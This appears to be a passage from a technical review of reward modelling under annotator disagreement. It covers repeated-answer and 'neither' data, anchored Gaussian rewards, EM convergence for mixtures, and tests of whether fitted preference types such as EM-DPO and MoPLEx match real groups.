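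Asking a person the same question twice reveals τ, the covariance between their two answers, coded as +1 and −1. It is also twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. For the 90/10 camps, these rates are 50% and 18%, so τ is 0.64. Repeats don't reveal α, which is why the first and last populations in the table have the same 58%. Letting people answer "neither" reveals α but not τ, so a developer who wants both needs both kinds of data.

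Asking people the same question twice could also help Oh and Shah's method. Nobody in their set-up answers the same pair twice, so they can't observe the average squared lean on a pair and have to infer it from the other averages. With two answers from each person, they could measure it directly. But repeated answers to one pair can't replace the same person's answers to different pairs, because they show whether people disagree persistently about that pair but not whether the same people also disagree about other pairs.

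### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough to choose the right response for every comparison, if the developer sets a threshold for τ and another for α. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any comparison's true τ or α and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable probability of any mistake. Each comparison then needs the following numbers, multiplied by log(6Q/δ)/Γ²:

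| Type of answer | Multiplier | Example: one comparison, Γ = 0.13, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Single forced choices | 128 | about 36,000 |
| Pairs of repeated answers | 32 | about 9,000 |
| Choices with a "neither" option | 2 | about 570 |

α needs the fewest answers because the developer can simply count how often people say "neither". To get τ, one has to subtract the square of an estimated average from another estimated average, and both contain errors.

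These guarantees are very conservative. In simulations with the same Γ, 512 single choices per comparison and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds of answer were enough to pick the right response reliably. That is still far more than the three to five votes per pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. With so few votes, the basic estimate of τ is also too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of single votes. For five votes on an evenly split comparison, this bias is 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction for the bias, but it doesn't reduce the noise. A developer with few votes per pair could estimate the average τ over thousands of comparisons much more easily than the τ of any one of them.

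All the experiments use synthetic data generated from the model itself. They confirm that the formulas work when the assumptions hold, but they don't test whether real annotators satisfy those assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that a person's repeated answers are independent given who they are. Suppose everyone flips a coin the first time, but when asked again, 64% remember their answer and repeat it, and the rest flip again. The two answers then agree 82% of the time, just as they do for the two camps, so the developer would estimate τ as 0.64 even though there is no lasting disagreement. Waiting longer before repeating the question or hiding the repeat among other questions would reduce this problem. Asking about a different prompt avoids it, but requires assuming that the person's preferences carry over from one prompt to the other.

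The assumption that annotators with no preference choose by a fair coin flip also matters. Suppose 20% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the remaining 60% have no preference but click A four times out of five because it is longer. A then wins 68% of the votes, even though equal numbers prefer A and B. Adding a "neither" button may change behaviour, since some annotators will press it to save effort.

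Finally, a high τ doesn't show that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ also reflects any other stable difference, such as two ways of reading the guidelines. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response looks perfectly consistent if the responses stay in place and completely random if their positions change. Similarly, α combines people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them or refuse to answer.

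### Ratings against a fixed standard

Some reward models try to learn disagreement without any record of who answered. In a Gaussian reward model, each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much its value varies. A beats B with probability

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons don't identify this model. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, which is harmless, but neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number. If A leads B by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A leads by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, it also wins 92% of the time. Annotators compare only responses to the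 same prompt, so the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt. The fitted standard deviations then wouldn't show which prompts people disagree about most.

The proposed remedy is to add two "anchor" labels to each response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. An annotator might say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of labels above each threshold. Then

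s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Thresholds fixed at 0 and 1 provide a unit that comparisons lack. If 84% of labels put a response above the first threshold and 50% put it above the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 98% put it above the first and 50% above the second, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is only about 0.5.

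This repair assumes a normal distribution. The two unknowns can always be chosen to match the two shares, so the labels can't be used to test that assumption, and two opposing camps would look like one group with a large standard deviation. A third threshold would at least allow a check. The repair also requires all annotators to use the same thresholds. If some are stricter, that variation adds to the estimated standard deviation, even if everybody agrees about how good the response is. A developer could correct for this by having each annotator rate many responses and recording who gave which rating.

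Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones as both datasets grow. The smaller dataset determines the rate of convergence, which slows as the number of features increases. With ten features and moderately smooth functions (a smoothness index of 2), halving the error bound takes 128 times as much data.

Fang and colleagues also test the method on four datasets in which annotators disagree. With HelpSteer3 and a small Llama model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores 79.4% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and a Gaussian one scores 78.7%. Adding anchors raises the Gaussian model's accuracy to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on where the anchors come from. In these tests the anchors came from another reward model's or a language model judge's scores, with cut-offs at fixed quantiles, and not from annotators. The models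 without anchors didn't receive this extra information, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the judge considers good. And since each response has only one score, from one judge, the anchors measure how hard that judge's scores are to predict, not how much people disagree about the response.

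## What do convergence guarantees for the fitting algorithm prove?

With enough linked answers, the data can determine each type's reward and share. The developer still has to find them by maximising the likelihood, usually with expectation–maximisation (EM), and the likelihood of a mixture model can have several peaks. Some theorems about EM guarantee only that no step lowers the likelihood. Others guarantee that EM reaches the true values from almost any starting point, but only under assumptions that mixtures of reward models rarely meet.

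### One iteration of EM

EM begins with a guess at the types and then alternates between two steps. The E-step treats the current types as correct and computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given their answers. This is the posterior probability. For annotator h and type k, it is

γₕₖ = wₖ Pₖ(h) / ∑ₗ wₗ Pₗ(h),

where wₖ is the type's share of the population and Pₖ(h) is the probability that type k would give all of h's answers. The M-step refits each type to everybody's comparisons, with annotator h's comparisons weighted by γₕₖ. It also sets each type's share to its average posterior.

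Suppose two annotators each answer three questions of the same kind. One chooses A every time, and the other never does. The developer guesses that there are two equally common types of annotator, who choose A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4.

The first type would choose A three times with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and the second with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The annotator who always chose A therefore belongs to the first type with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064) = 0.84. For the annotator who never chose A, the same calculation gives 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.216) = 0.11. In the M-step, the first type's new probability of choosing A is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.11) = 0.88, and the second type's is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.89) = 0.15.

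| | Start | After one iteration | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type chooses A | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Second type chooses A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| First type's share | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Log-likelihood | −3.70 | −2.24 | −1.41 |

The probabilities approach 1 and 0, and the log-likelihood approaches its maximum of −1.39.

EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, does the same with language models in place of the two probabilities. It keeps one copy of the model for each type and uses DPO's formula to turn each copy's text probabilities into rewards. The E-step multiplies the probabilities of all of an annotator's choices. The M-step trains every copy with DPO, weighting each comparison by the annotator's posterior probability of being that copy's type. If the copies share no parameters, each type has its own training run. Memory use grows in proportion to the number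 of types.

### Types that start out identical

Suppose the developer starts both types at 0.6. Each answer then has the same probability under both types, so the E-step gives each annotator posteriors equal to the shares. The M-step then fits both types to the same data with the same relative weights. Both move to 0.5, the overall rate at which people chose A, and stay there. The log-likelihood is −4.16, far below the maximum. Zhao, Li and Sun (2018), in *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models*, describe the same problem for two bell curves whose estimated centres start at the same point.

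This matters for EM-DPO because its algorithm listing starts with identical copies of one model and equal shares. DPO measures each copy's reward relative to the starting model, so at first every response has a reward of zero and every annotator is equally likely to belong to each type. Random differences between training runs might separate the copies, but not necessarily in ways that match how annotators disagree. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore take their initial assignments from K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around K centres. They suggest that annotators' demographics, or a language model's guesses, might give a more robust start.

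In the example with two annotators, a small initial difference is enough to separate the types. If their probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49, the first rises to 0.53, 0.59, 0.75 and 0.96 over four iterations. The point where both probabilities equal 0.5 is a saddle point. The likelihood rises if they move apart from there, but falls if both increase or both decrease by the same amount.

### Why the likelihood never falls

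The proof takes only a few lines. For one annotator, with the posteriors γₖ from the E-step held fixed,

log ∑ₖ wₖ Pₖ = log ∑ₖ γₖ (wₖ Pₖ / γₖ) ≥ ∑ₖ γₖ log(wₖ Pₖ / γₖ).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). At the current parameters the two sides are equal, since the E-step makes wₖ Pₖ / γₖ the same for every type. Adding up the right-hand side over annotators therefore gives a lower bound that touches the log-likelihood at the current parameters. The M-step chooses the parameters that maximise this bound, so

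new log-likelihood ≥ new bound ≥ old bound = old log-likelihood.

In the first iteration of the example, the bound rises from −3.70 to −2.96. The log-likelihood has to rise by at least as much, and it reaches −2.24.

The argument requires only that the M-step raise the bound, not that it find the best parameters. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee even this. EM-DPO's experiments used one pass through the data for each M-step, which can leave the bound lower than before.

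Some versions of EM deliberately give up the guarantee that the likelihood never falls from one step to the next. Fang and colleagues list several ways to carry out the M-step for Plackett–Luce mixtures. Gormley and Murphy's method for the Irish election data increases a simpler lower bound at each step, which preserves the guarantee. Other methods match averages computed from the data or maximise a likelihood built from smaller pieces of each ranking. These avoid a difficult optimisation problem, but the full likelihood can fall because they don't maximise the original bound.

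### Where EM can stop

The log-likelihood of a set of choices can't exceed zero, so if it never falls, it must level off. According to the summary in *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (Chandak and Dullerud, 2026), Wu proved in 1983 that EM converges to a stationary point of the likelihood if the function that the M-step maximises is continuous in both the old and new parameters.

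A stationary point, where the slope is zero, may be the highest peak, a lower peak or a saddle point, and the theorem doesn't establish which. It also doesn't assume that the model is true, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are close to the real types. The general theory doesn't guarantee convergence to the maximum likelihood estimate, which Zhao and colleagues claim for Gormley and Murphy's algorithm.

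Bradley–Terry probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, so a mixture of reward models satisfies the continuity condition. The rewards must also stay bounded, but in the worked example they don't, because for a type that always chooses A, A's reward must be infinitely higher than the alternative's. The penalty on large rewards that helps with unanimous votes would also help here.

Lower peaks are a more serious problem. Jin, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2016 that they can exist for mixtures of three or more Gaussians (bell curves), even if the curves are equally common and far apart. Zhao, Li and Sun cite this result as the reason theorems for more than two Gaussians assume a good starting point.

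Something similar could happen with annotators. Suppose there are three equally common groups. Two like short answers, but one of these likes jokes and the other dislikes them. The third group likes long answers. If EM starts with one fitted type near the short-answer groups and two near the long-answer group, the single type will settle between the two short-answer groups, with no preference about jokes. If each annotator answers many questions, the short-answer annotators' choices will fit the other two types so poorly that the E-step gives those types almost no weight on these annotators' comparisons. The M-step will then barely move either type. The developer would get two nearly identical long-answer types and miss the disagreement about jokes, even if the data contained plenty of evidence for it.

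### Starting near the truth

Stronger theorems are possible when EM starts close enough to the true parameters, and Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2017) developed a general method for proving that it then converges. If each iteration with unlimited data would shrink the distance to the true parameters by a fixed factor, and each iteration on the real sample lands close to where it would with unlimited data, then EM on the real sample ends up close to the true parameters. For example, if each iteration halves the distance but sampling adds an error of up to 0.01, the distance eventually falls to about 0.02 or less. The paper applies the method to mixtures of two Gaussians and of two linear regressions, among other problems.

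Zhao, Li and Sun extend the approach to any number of Gaussians, assuming that each Gaussian's share and spread are known. One version of their theorem requires the centres to be at least 30 standard deviations apart, even for one-dimensional data. This is probably much stricter than necessary. In their simulations with five Gaussians in ten dimensions, EM reached its final accuracy after about four iterations when the closest centres were 2 standard deviations apart. They never saw EM fail when the distance from each starting centre to its true centre was less than half the smallest distance between true centres.

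Separation also affects the accuracy of the final estimate. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) proves that, with enough separation, EM comes close to the best accuracy any method could guarantee, and that the number of iterations this takes grows only as the logarithm of the sample size. The greater the separation, the closer EM gets to the estimates it would have produced if each point were labeled with the bell curve it came from.

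The separation between annotator types depends partly on how many questions each person answers. EM should therefore work better when each person answers more questions, although the Gaussian theorems don't prove this.

Kwon and Caramanis (2019), in *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions*, study data that look a little more like reward modelling. Each observation is a number y = β · x + noise, where x is a list of features and the weights β depend on a hidden type. With k equally common types, their convergence guarantee requires the gap between any two types' weights to be at least about k times the noise, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the starting error to be at most about 1/k of the smallest gap. To simplify the proof, they also use a fresh batch of data in each iteration, which developers normally don't do.

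### Two linear regressions from almost any start

With two types, EM can converge to the right weights without a good starting point. Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of the EM Algorithm*, study a mixture of two linear regressions with opposite weights, β and −β. They assume that both types are equally common, the features and noise are normally distributed, and the noise level is known. With unlimited data, EM started at random then finds the weights with probability one, up to swapping the labels.

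The likelihood in this problem has no local maxima lower than the global maximum. It does have saddle points, but they lie in directions at right angles to the true weights, and a random start almost surely avoids those directions. The estimate may initially move further from the true weights, so the proof is based on the angle between the two, which shrinks at every iteration. Once the angle is small enough, the distance shrinks too. For finite data, Kwon and colleagues prove that the estimate gets close to the true weights if each iteration uses fresh data.

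This is consistent with the earlier result that anonymous comparisons can't reveal two equal and opposite camps, because the data are different. In a linear regression, we can estimate how strongly a person's weights respond to x from the size of y, even without knowing the person's camp, because the average of y² is (β · x)² plus a constant for the noise. A pairwise choice is coded as +1 or −1, so y² is always 1 and the same calculation reveals nothing about the weights.

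Qian, Zhang and Chen (2019), in *Global Convergence of Least Squares EM for Demixing Two Log-Concave Densities*, prove that a variant of EM converges from a random start for a class of bell-shaped distributions that includes the logistic. This comes closer to the Bradley–Terry model in one respect, because Bradley–Terry choices can be generated by adding logistic noise to the reward gap between A and B and choosing A if the result is positive. But the theorem assumes that the data contain these noisy numbers, while a reward modeller sees only whether each number was positive.

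### Results for preference data

Chandak and Dullerud say there is almost no literature on EM's convergence for non-Gaussian mixtures. Their theorem covers an equally weighted mixture of two exponential distributions whose scales differ by a known factor, and it guarantees convergence only if that factor is below about 11.5. This extends the theory beyond Gaussians, but it is still far from covering mixtures with several unknown rewards.

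The closest result for pairwise preferences comes from Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*. They look at chatbot users who choose between responses from two models, A and B, and they want to filter out careless users. Someone with attentiveness η, a number between 0 and 1, chooses model A's response with probability

½ + η (μ − ½),

where μ is the average rate at which attentive users prefer model A. A user with η = 0 flips a coin. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across the population, and the developer then trains only on answers from users who seem attentive.

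Cai and Li prove that EM's estimate approaches the true distribution of attentiveness as the numbers of users and answers per user grow. They show that, with unlimited data, the likelihood has only one stationary point, so EM cannot converge to any other point. This is a global guarantee for preference data, but the problem is much easier than fitting several rewards because people differ only in a single number, which shows in how often they choose model A.

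The theorem also assumes that μ is known. If it isn't, a fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 can't be distinguished from a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1, because both choose model A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert labels, but this may not be accurate enough. With 30 labels and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 0.69, a fully attentive user would appear to have η = 0.53.

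More importantly for mixed preferences, the model can't represent people who pay attention but disagree with the majority. A user who prefers model B's style and chooses it 70% of the time has a best-fitting η of zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. The algorithm could therefore converge perfectly and still lead the developer to discard a minority's preferences.

None of these theorems guarantees that EM, started from an arbitrary point, will find the correct types in a mixture of Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM may converge to saddle points, and they leave its convergence with large language models to future research.

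### Moments and spectral starts

EM isn't the only way to fit a mixture. The method of moments picks some averages that depend on the unknown parameters and solves for the parameters that reproduce them. Suppose that two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, and that each person answers twice. Two answers from the same person agree with probability

(0.5 + δ)² + (0.5 − δ)² = 0.5 + 2δ².

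If 82% of people give the same answer when asked twice, then δ = 0.4, so one type chooses A 90% of the time and the other 10%. This calculation needs no starting guess or iterations.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to rankings from two Plackett–Luce types and prove that it is consistent when there are four or more items. In their experiments, it was much faster than Gormley and Murphy's version of EM and about as accurate. But most moment equations are harder to solve than the one above, so a developer may have to search for the parameters that come closest to satisfying them. That search can also get stuck at a local optimum.

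Spectral methods arrange the averages in a matrix or a larger array and search for directions that reveal the types. The earlier calculation with three answers per person, which recovered the two camps from the eigenvectors of a matrix, is a simple example. These methods can be sensitive to errors in the averages, so statisticians often use them to find a rough solution and then improve it with EM. Fang and colleagues describe a version of this approach for Plackett–Luce mixtures, by Nguyen and Zhang (2023), that gets its starting values from clustering and least squares.

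For linear regressions, Kwon and Caramanis explain that this combination can provide the good starting point their theorem requires if no type's weights are a weighted sum of the others'. Without that condition, they know of no algorithm guaranteed to run in a manageable time. The condition fails for two types with exactly opposite weights and for any three types whose rewards depend on only two features.

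### Assigning each annotator to one type

Hard assignment is a simpler alternative to EM. The algorithm assigns each annotator entirely to the type that best explains their answers, rather than dividing them between types according to the posteriors. It then refits each type to its members and repeats. Chidambaram and colleagues classify MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which aims to protect the worst-off group, as a hard-assignment method and argue that EM has better theoretical guarantees.

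One reason is that hard assignment can exaggerate disagreement even with unlimited annotators. Suppose each person answers three questions of the same kind, and the algorithm fits two types of annotator. If one type starts out leaning towards A and the other leans equally strongly towards B, the algorithm will assign each person to the type that matches the majority of their answers. The next table shows where it stops.

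| Population | True probabilities of choosing A | Fitted by hard assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 75% and 25% |
| Two weakly opposed camps | 60% and 40% | 76% and 24% |
| Two strongly opposed camps | 90% and 10% | 91% and 9% |

Hard assignment puts a coin-flipper who happens to choose A twice in the same group as someone who chose it three times, so it treats chance as a preference. The fitted types are almost the same for coin-flippers as for the weakly opposed camps. Maximising the mixture likelihood would distinguish the two populations because it allows for either type producing any set of answers. The problem shrinks as people answer more questions. With 21 answers each, hard assignment would still split the coin-flippers into two types, but their fitted probabilities of choosing A would be 59% and 41%.

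### Types that nearly coincide

Even the best fit can be inaccurate if two types are nearly the same, or if the developer fits more types than exist. If everybody flips a coin, δ is zero in the earlier formula for self-agreement, 0.5 + 2δ², and people agree with themselves half the time. With 10,000 people, the standard error of that rate is 0.5 percentage points. A sample could easily show 50.5% agreement by chance, and the best-fitting types would then choose A 55% and 45% of the time.

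The error is large because the data determine δ², not δ. Halving the error in δ requires cutting the error in the agreement rate to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people, whereas four times as many would be enough in most estimation problems. This difficulty disappears when the types are well separated. For the camps that choose A 90% and 10% of the time, 10,000 people would give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points in each type's probability.

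Small differences between types are also hard to detect. If two types choose A 52% and 48% of the time, a person's two answers to the same question match 50.08% of the time. Distinguishing this reliably from coin-flipping would take about three million people with two answers each. More answers per person would help.

EM itself also slows down when the types coincide. With unlimited people and two answers from each, one iteration changes δ to

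a δ / (0.5 + 2δ²),

where a is the real self-agreement rate. If two camps really choose A 90% and 10% of the time, a is 0.82. Starting from a guess of 60% and 40%, EM gets to 89% and 11% in five iterations. But if everyone flips a coin and EM starts from 90% and 10%, it is still at 64% and 36% after five iterations. After 100, it has reached only 53.5% and 46.5%.

Chidambaram and colleagues ran EM-DPO for five iterations. Their language models don't follow this formula, so we can't use it to work out how far they were from convergence. But the formula does show that after a short run, some differences between the fitted types can come from the starting guess rather than the annotators.

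The model's predictions can become accurate long before its estimates of the types do. After five iterations on coin-flippers, the model predicts that people agree with themselves 54% of the time, only 4 points above the truth, while each type's probability is off by 14 points. *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm* (2025) studies the predictions of a model that fits several Gaussians to data from just one. EM's predicted distribution approaches the real one exponentially fast for certain arrangements of the centres and shares, provided that EM starts near the truth. This result helps a developer who only wants to predict the data, but is less useful to one who wants to know how many groups there are.

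### When several populations fit equally well

If the data don't identify the types, EM can converge to the highest possible likelihood and still give an answer that depends on where it started. Suppose each person makes one anonymous choice and 70% choose A. The table shows where EM ends up from two starting guesses, both of which assume the types are equally common.

| Starting probabilities of choosing A | Result after one iteration |
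|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 52% of people choose A with probability 74%, the other 48% with probability 66% |
| 90% and 10% | 66% of people choose A with probability 95%, the other 34% with probability 21% |

Both results predict that A wins 70% of the time, so both reach the maximum likelihood, and further iterations change nothing. The developer's guess alone determines whether the result suggests that nearly everyone agrees or that a third of the population strongly prefers B.

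Guaranteeing convergence to the true parameters therefore requires assuming or proving that the data identify them. Cai and Li meet this requirement by fixing μ. They also propose a version of EM that adds prior knowledge to the M-step, such as a belief that μ is no higher than 0.7. This can give a unique answer where the data alone allow several, but that answer then depends on the developer's belief. If the belief is wrong, collecting more of the same data won't correct it.

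A developer can run EM from many starting points. Runs that end with a lower likelihood than others either stopped too early or got stuck. If several runs reach the same likelihood but find different types, and not just the same types with different labels, the data probably determine the types only weakly or not at all. Agreement between all the runs is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they found the highest possible likelihood, especially if they all started from similar groupings of the annotators.

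## Do the types that fitted mixtures find correspond to real groups?

EM returns as many types as the developer asks for, whether or not the annotators fall into groups, so its output alone is not evidence that the types are real. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, says that modelling preferences with several hidden user types "identifies distinct preference clusters". Supporting a claim like this requires a test of recovery, which compares the fitted types with groups known independently. Many experiments test only whether a mixture predicts new choices better than a single reward model does, which it can do without finding any real groups.

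### Simulated personalities and countries

Chidambaram and colleagues created the groups themselves in both of their tests. In the personality test described earlier, EM-DPO with three-way choices correctly predicted 58% of choices for each of the two opposite personalities, compared with about 77% for models given the true types.

The scores for the opposite groups suggest that EM may have partly separated them. A model that predicts a share p of one group's pairwise choices should predict 1 − p of the opposite group's, so one model's two scores should add up to about 100%. The single model's scores add up to 104%, which could easily be chance if each score comes from 256 choices, the number of evaluation examples in the paper's settings. EM-DPO's scores add up to 107% with pairwise choices, which could also be chance, but to 117% with three-way choices, which almost certainly requires two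 different models.

However, the scoring is generous. For each personality, Chidambaram and colleagues pick whichever of their four fitted models has the highest average reward margin (the winner's reward minus the loser's) on that personality's data. Even if each model favoured one of two opposite personalities at random, there would be a seven in eight chance that each of the two had at least one model favouring it.

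The remaining gap could be because EM stopped at a poor solution or because the models with the true types had more data. Starting EM from the true types, on the same data, would help separate these explanations.

The other test simulates 1,500 people from four countries, each of whom answers 32 survey questions according to their country's real distribution of opinions. The table gives the share of choices each method predicts correctly.

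| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Clustering by K-means, then one model per cluster | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| True countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

On average, knowing the true countries improves on the single model by only 1 percentage point. The countries apparently have similar enough opinions on most of these questions that a method could miss the groups entirely and still predict almost as well as possible.

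EM-DPO has larger reward margins than the models given the true countries, and Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries. But larger margins don't necessarily mean better predictions, because multiplying every reward by 1.4 would raise the margins by 40% without changing any predictions. In Pakistan, EM-DPO predicts slightly fewer choices correctly than the model given the true countries, even though its margin is 1.62 and the other model's is 1.18.

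### Criteria and constructed profiles

Li and colleagues directly measure how well fitted types recover known groups. In their UltraFeedback test, each prompt has four responses, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They keep only cases where the criteria give different rankings, hide which criterion produced each ranking, and fit four types. Their other test uses pairwise comparisons from PERSONA, a dataset of constructed user profiles. They select 12 profiles that differ in age, sex and race, and fit 12 types.

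MoPLEx has been compared with three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. One of them, from *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), lets each type's share vary with the prompt.

| Method | Correct criterion, UltraFeedback | Correct profile, PERSONA | Pairs predicted, UltraFeedback | Pairs predicted, PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (DPO) | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
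| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The three older mixtures seem to have recovered almost nothing. Random guessing would find the right criterion 25% of the time and the right profile 8% of the time, but Li and colleagues match the fitted types to the true ones to maximize agreement. With 12 types and only 258 test comparisons, a rough calculation suggests that this matching alone would raise the 8% to about 18%.

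MoPLEx does much better, and its result on UltraFeedback is good evidence that it can separate four ways of ranking. But the four ways are different criteria, so the test doesn't show that people fall into four groups. The test also excludes cases where all the criteria agree, and people in a real population may agree much more often.

MoPLEx's 57% accuracy on PERSONA is too high to come from the choices alone. A choice between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so for any given pair, the algorithm can assign choices to at most two of the 12 profiles. If the profiles are equally common and judge the same kinds of pairs, no algorithm could be right more than 2/12 of the time, or 17%. MoPLEx must therefore have used other information. Perhaps the prompts or responses differ between profiles, in which case it may be distinguishing the texts rather than the preferences.

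The predictions may also be circular. Li and colleagues use the fitted mixture to infer the type behind a test ranking, then use that type's model to predict the ranking. If they infer the type from the same ranking, a mixture with one type that always chooses A and another that always chooses B would "predict" every choice correctly, even if the choices were coin flips. The older mixtures' scores of around 50% on PERSONA are evidence against this, because circularity should have raised those scores too.

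### Types that don't belong to people

MiCRo assumes that every comparison comes from one of K types, with shares that depend on the prompt x:

P(A over B | x) = ∑ₖ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

Like the anonymous likelihood described earlier, this formula doesn't link choices made by the same person, so the fit can't provide evidence that its types are groups of people. Suppose everybody wants short answers about the weather and long ones about history. MiCRo could fit this population with a "short" type for weather prompts and a "long" type for history prompts, even though all the annotators have the same preferences.

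The shares are hard to interpret too. Shen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls them towards equality on every prompt. Suppose 90% of people always choose A over B and 10% always choose B. If the rewards can take any value, the lowest loss comes from two equally common types whose probabilities of choosing A average 90%. Both types must then choose A at least 80% of the time, so the fitted model has no type that prefers B. Because the comparisons are anonymous, they fit the 90/10 split and the two equal types equally well, and the model's choice between them depends on the penalty.

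MiCRo can still be useful. Shen and colleagues train it on datasets with ratings on several dimensions, such as HelpSteer2, after turning each dimension's ratings into pairwise choices. A second stage adjusts the shares using extra context, such as a user's instructions. They report that the fitted rewards beat their baselines on benchmarks with several dimensions. This result concerns prediction, and a developer who only needs a flexible reward model may not care what the types represent.

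### Annotators whose groups nobody planted

Tests on real annotators have been less encouraging. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, studied workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Along with the reward, their model learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each worker. They split 21 workers into two clusters by embedding and trained a reward model for each cluster. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model. They give no error bars, and all three models did only slightly better than chance.

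They also report which workers have similar embeddings, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With embeddings of 8 numbers, the most similar workers they list are 8 and 9, at 0.80. With 16 numbers, the most similar are 3 and 5, at 0.45, and none of the pairs listed for 8 numbers reappears. Random embeddings would look much the same. Among the 210 pairs of workers, we would expect about one similarity above 0.80 if each embedding were 8 random numbers, and about one above 0.60 if it were 16. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe the two clusters are real.

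Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) run a more careful test in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset with participants from five countries. They represent each response by 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model and fit a linear reward for each person, with one part shared by everyone and one part specific to that person. Setting all the individual parts to zero shows how much they contribute to predictions.

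The Community Alignment test used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the fitted one predicted about 67%. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the gain came from the shared part. Reducing the penalty on individual differences, even to zero, didn't help, and neither did looking only at the people with the most data. For 60 new people, fitting an individual part to five pairs from each lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. On PRISM, which has far less data per person, the individual parts also gave no reliable benefit.

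Such a null result could mean that the method can't find individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with known tastes. Each person's own fitted reward predicted their held-out choices about 40 percentage points better than another person's reward did. On the real datasets this advantage was about zero. They also added an artificial preference to PRISM's response data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data per person to find a preference of that strength.

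The second control is limited because it puts the artificial preference into the numbers that describe the responses, so those numbers necessarily capture what the simulated people care about. Real people may care about things that the numbers barely capture. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist. A mixture might also detect differences too weak to show up person by person, because it pools the answers of everyone in a type. The result is evidence against large, simple differences between people in these datasets, but it doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing.

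Their comparison with LoRe, an earlier method that gives each person a weighted average of a few shared rewards, shows how easily a flexible model can invent differences. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, less than the model it started from. (LoRe's creators had reported higher accuracy, but according to Eldagla and colleagues, a bug in preparing the data affected those results.)

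The shared rewards in such models also shouldn't be read as types. If people's weights can take any value, one can replace the shared rewards with weighted sums of one another, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get the same predictions. The data can therefore determine each person's total reward, but not the shared rewards that make it up.

### How many types?

Adding a type never lowers the highest achievable likelihood, because the extra type can copy an existing one. Developers therefore choose the number of types by testing the fit on new data or by penalizing each extra parameter.

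Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types by comparing reward margins on validation data from each group. Accuracy showed no trend, but the margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four for both datasets. The personality data had only three groups. They scored each group by its best model, so adding a model gave every group another chance at a higher score.

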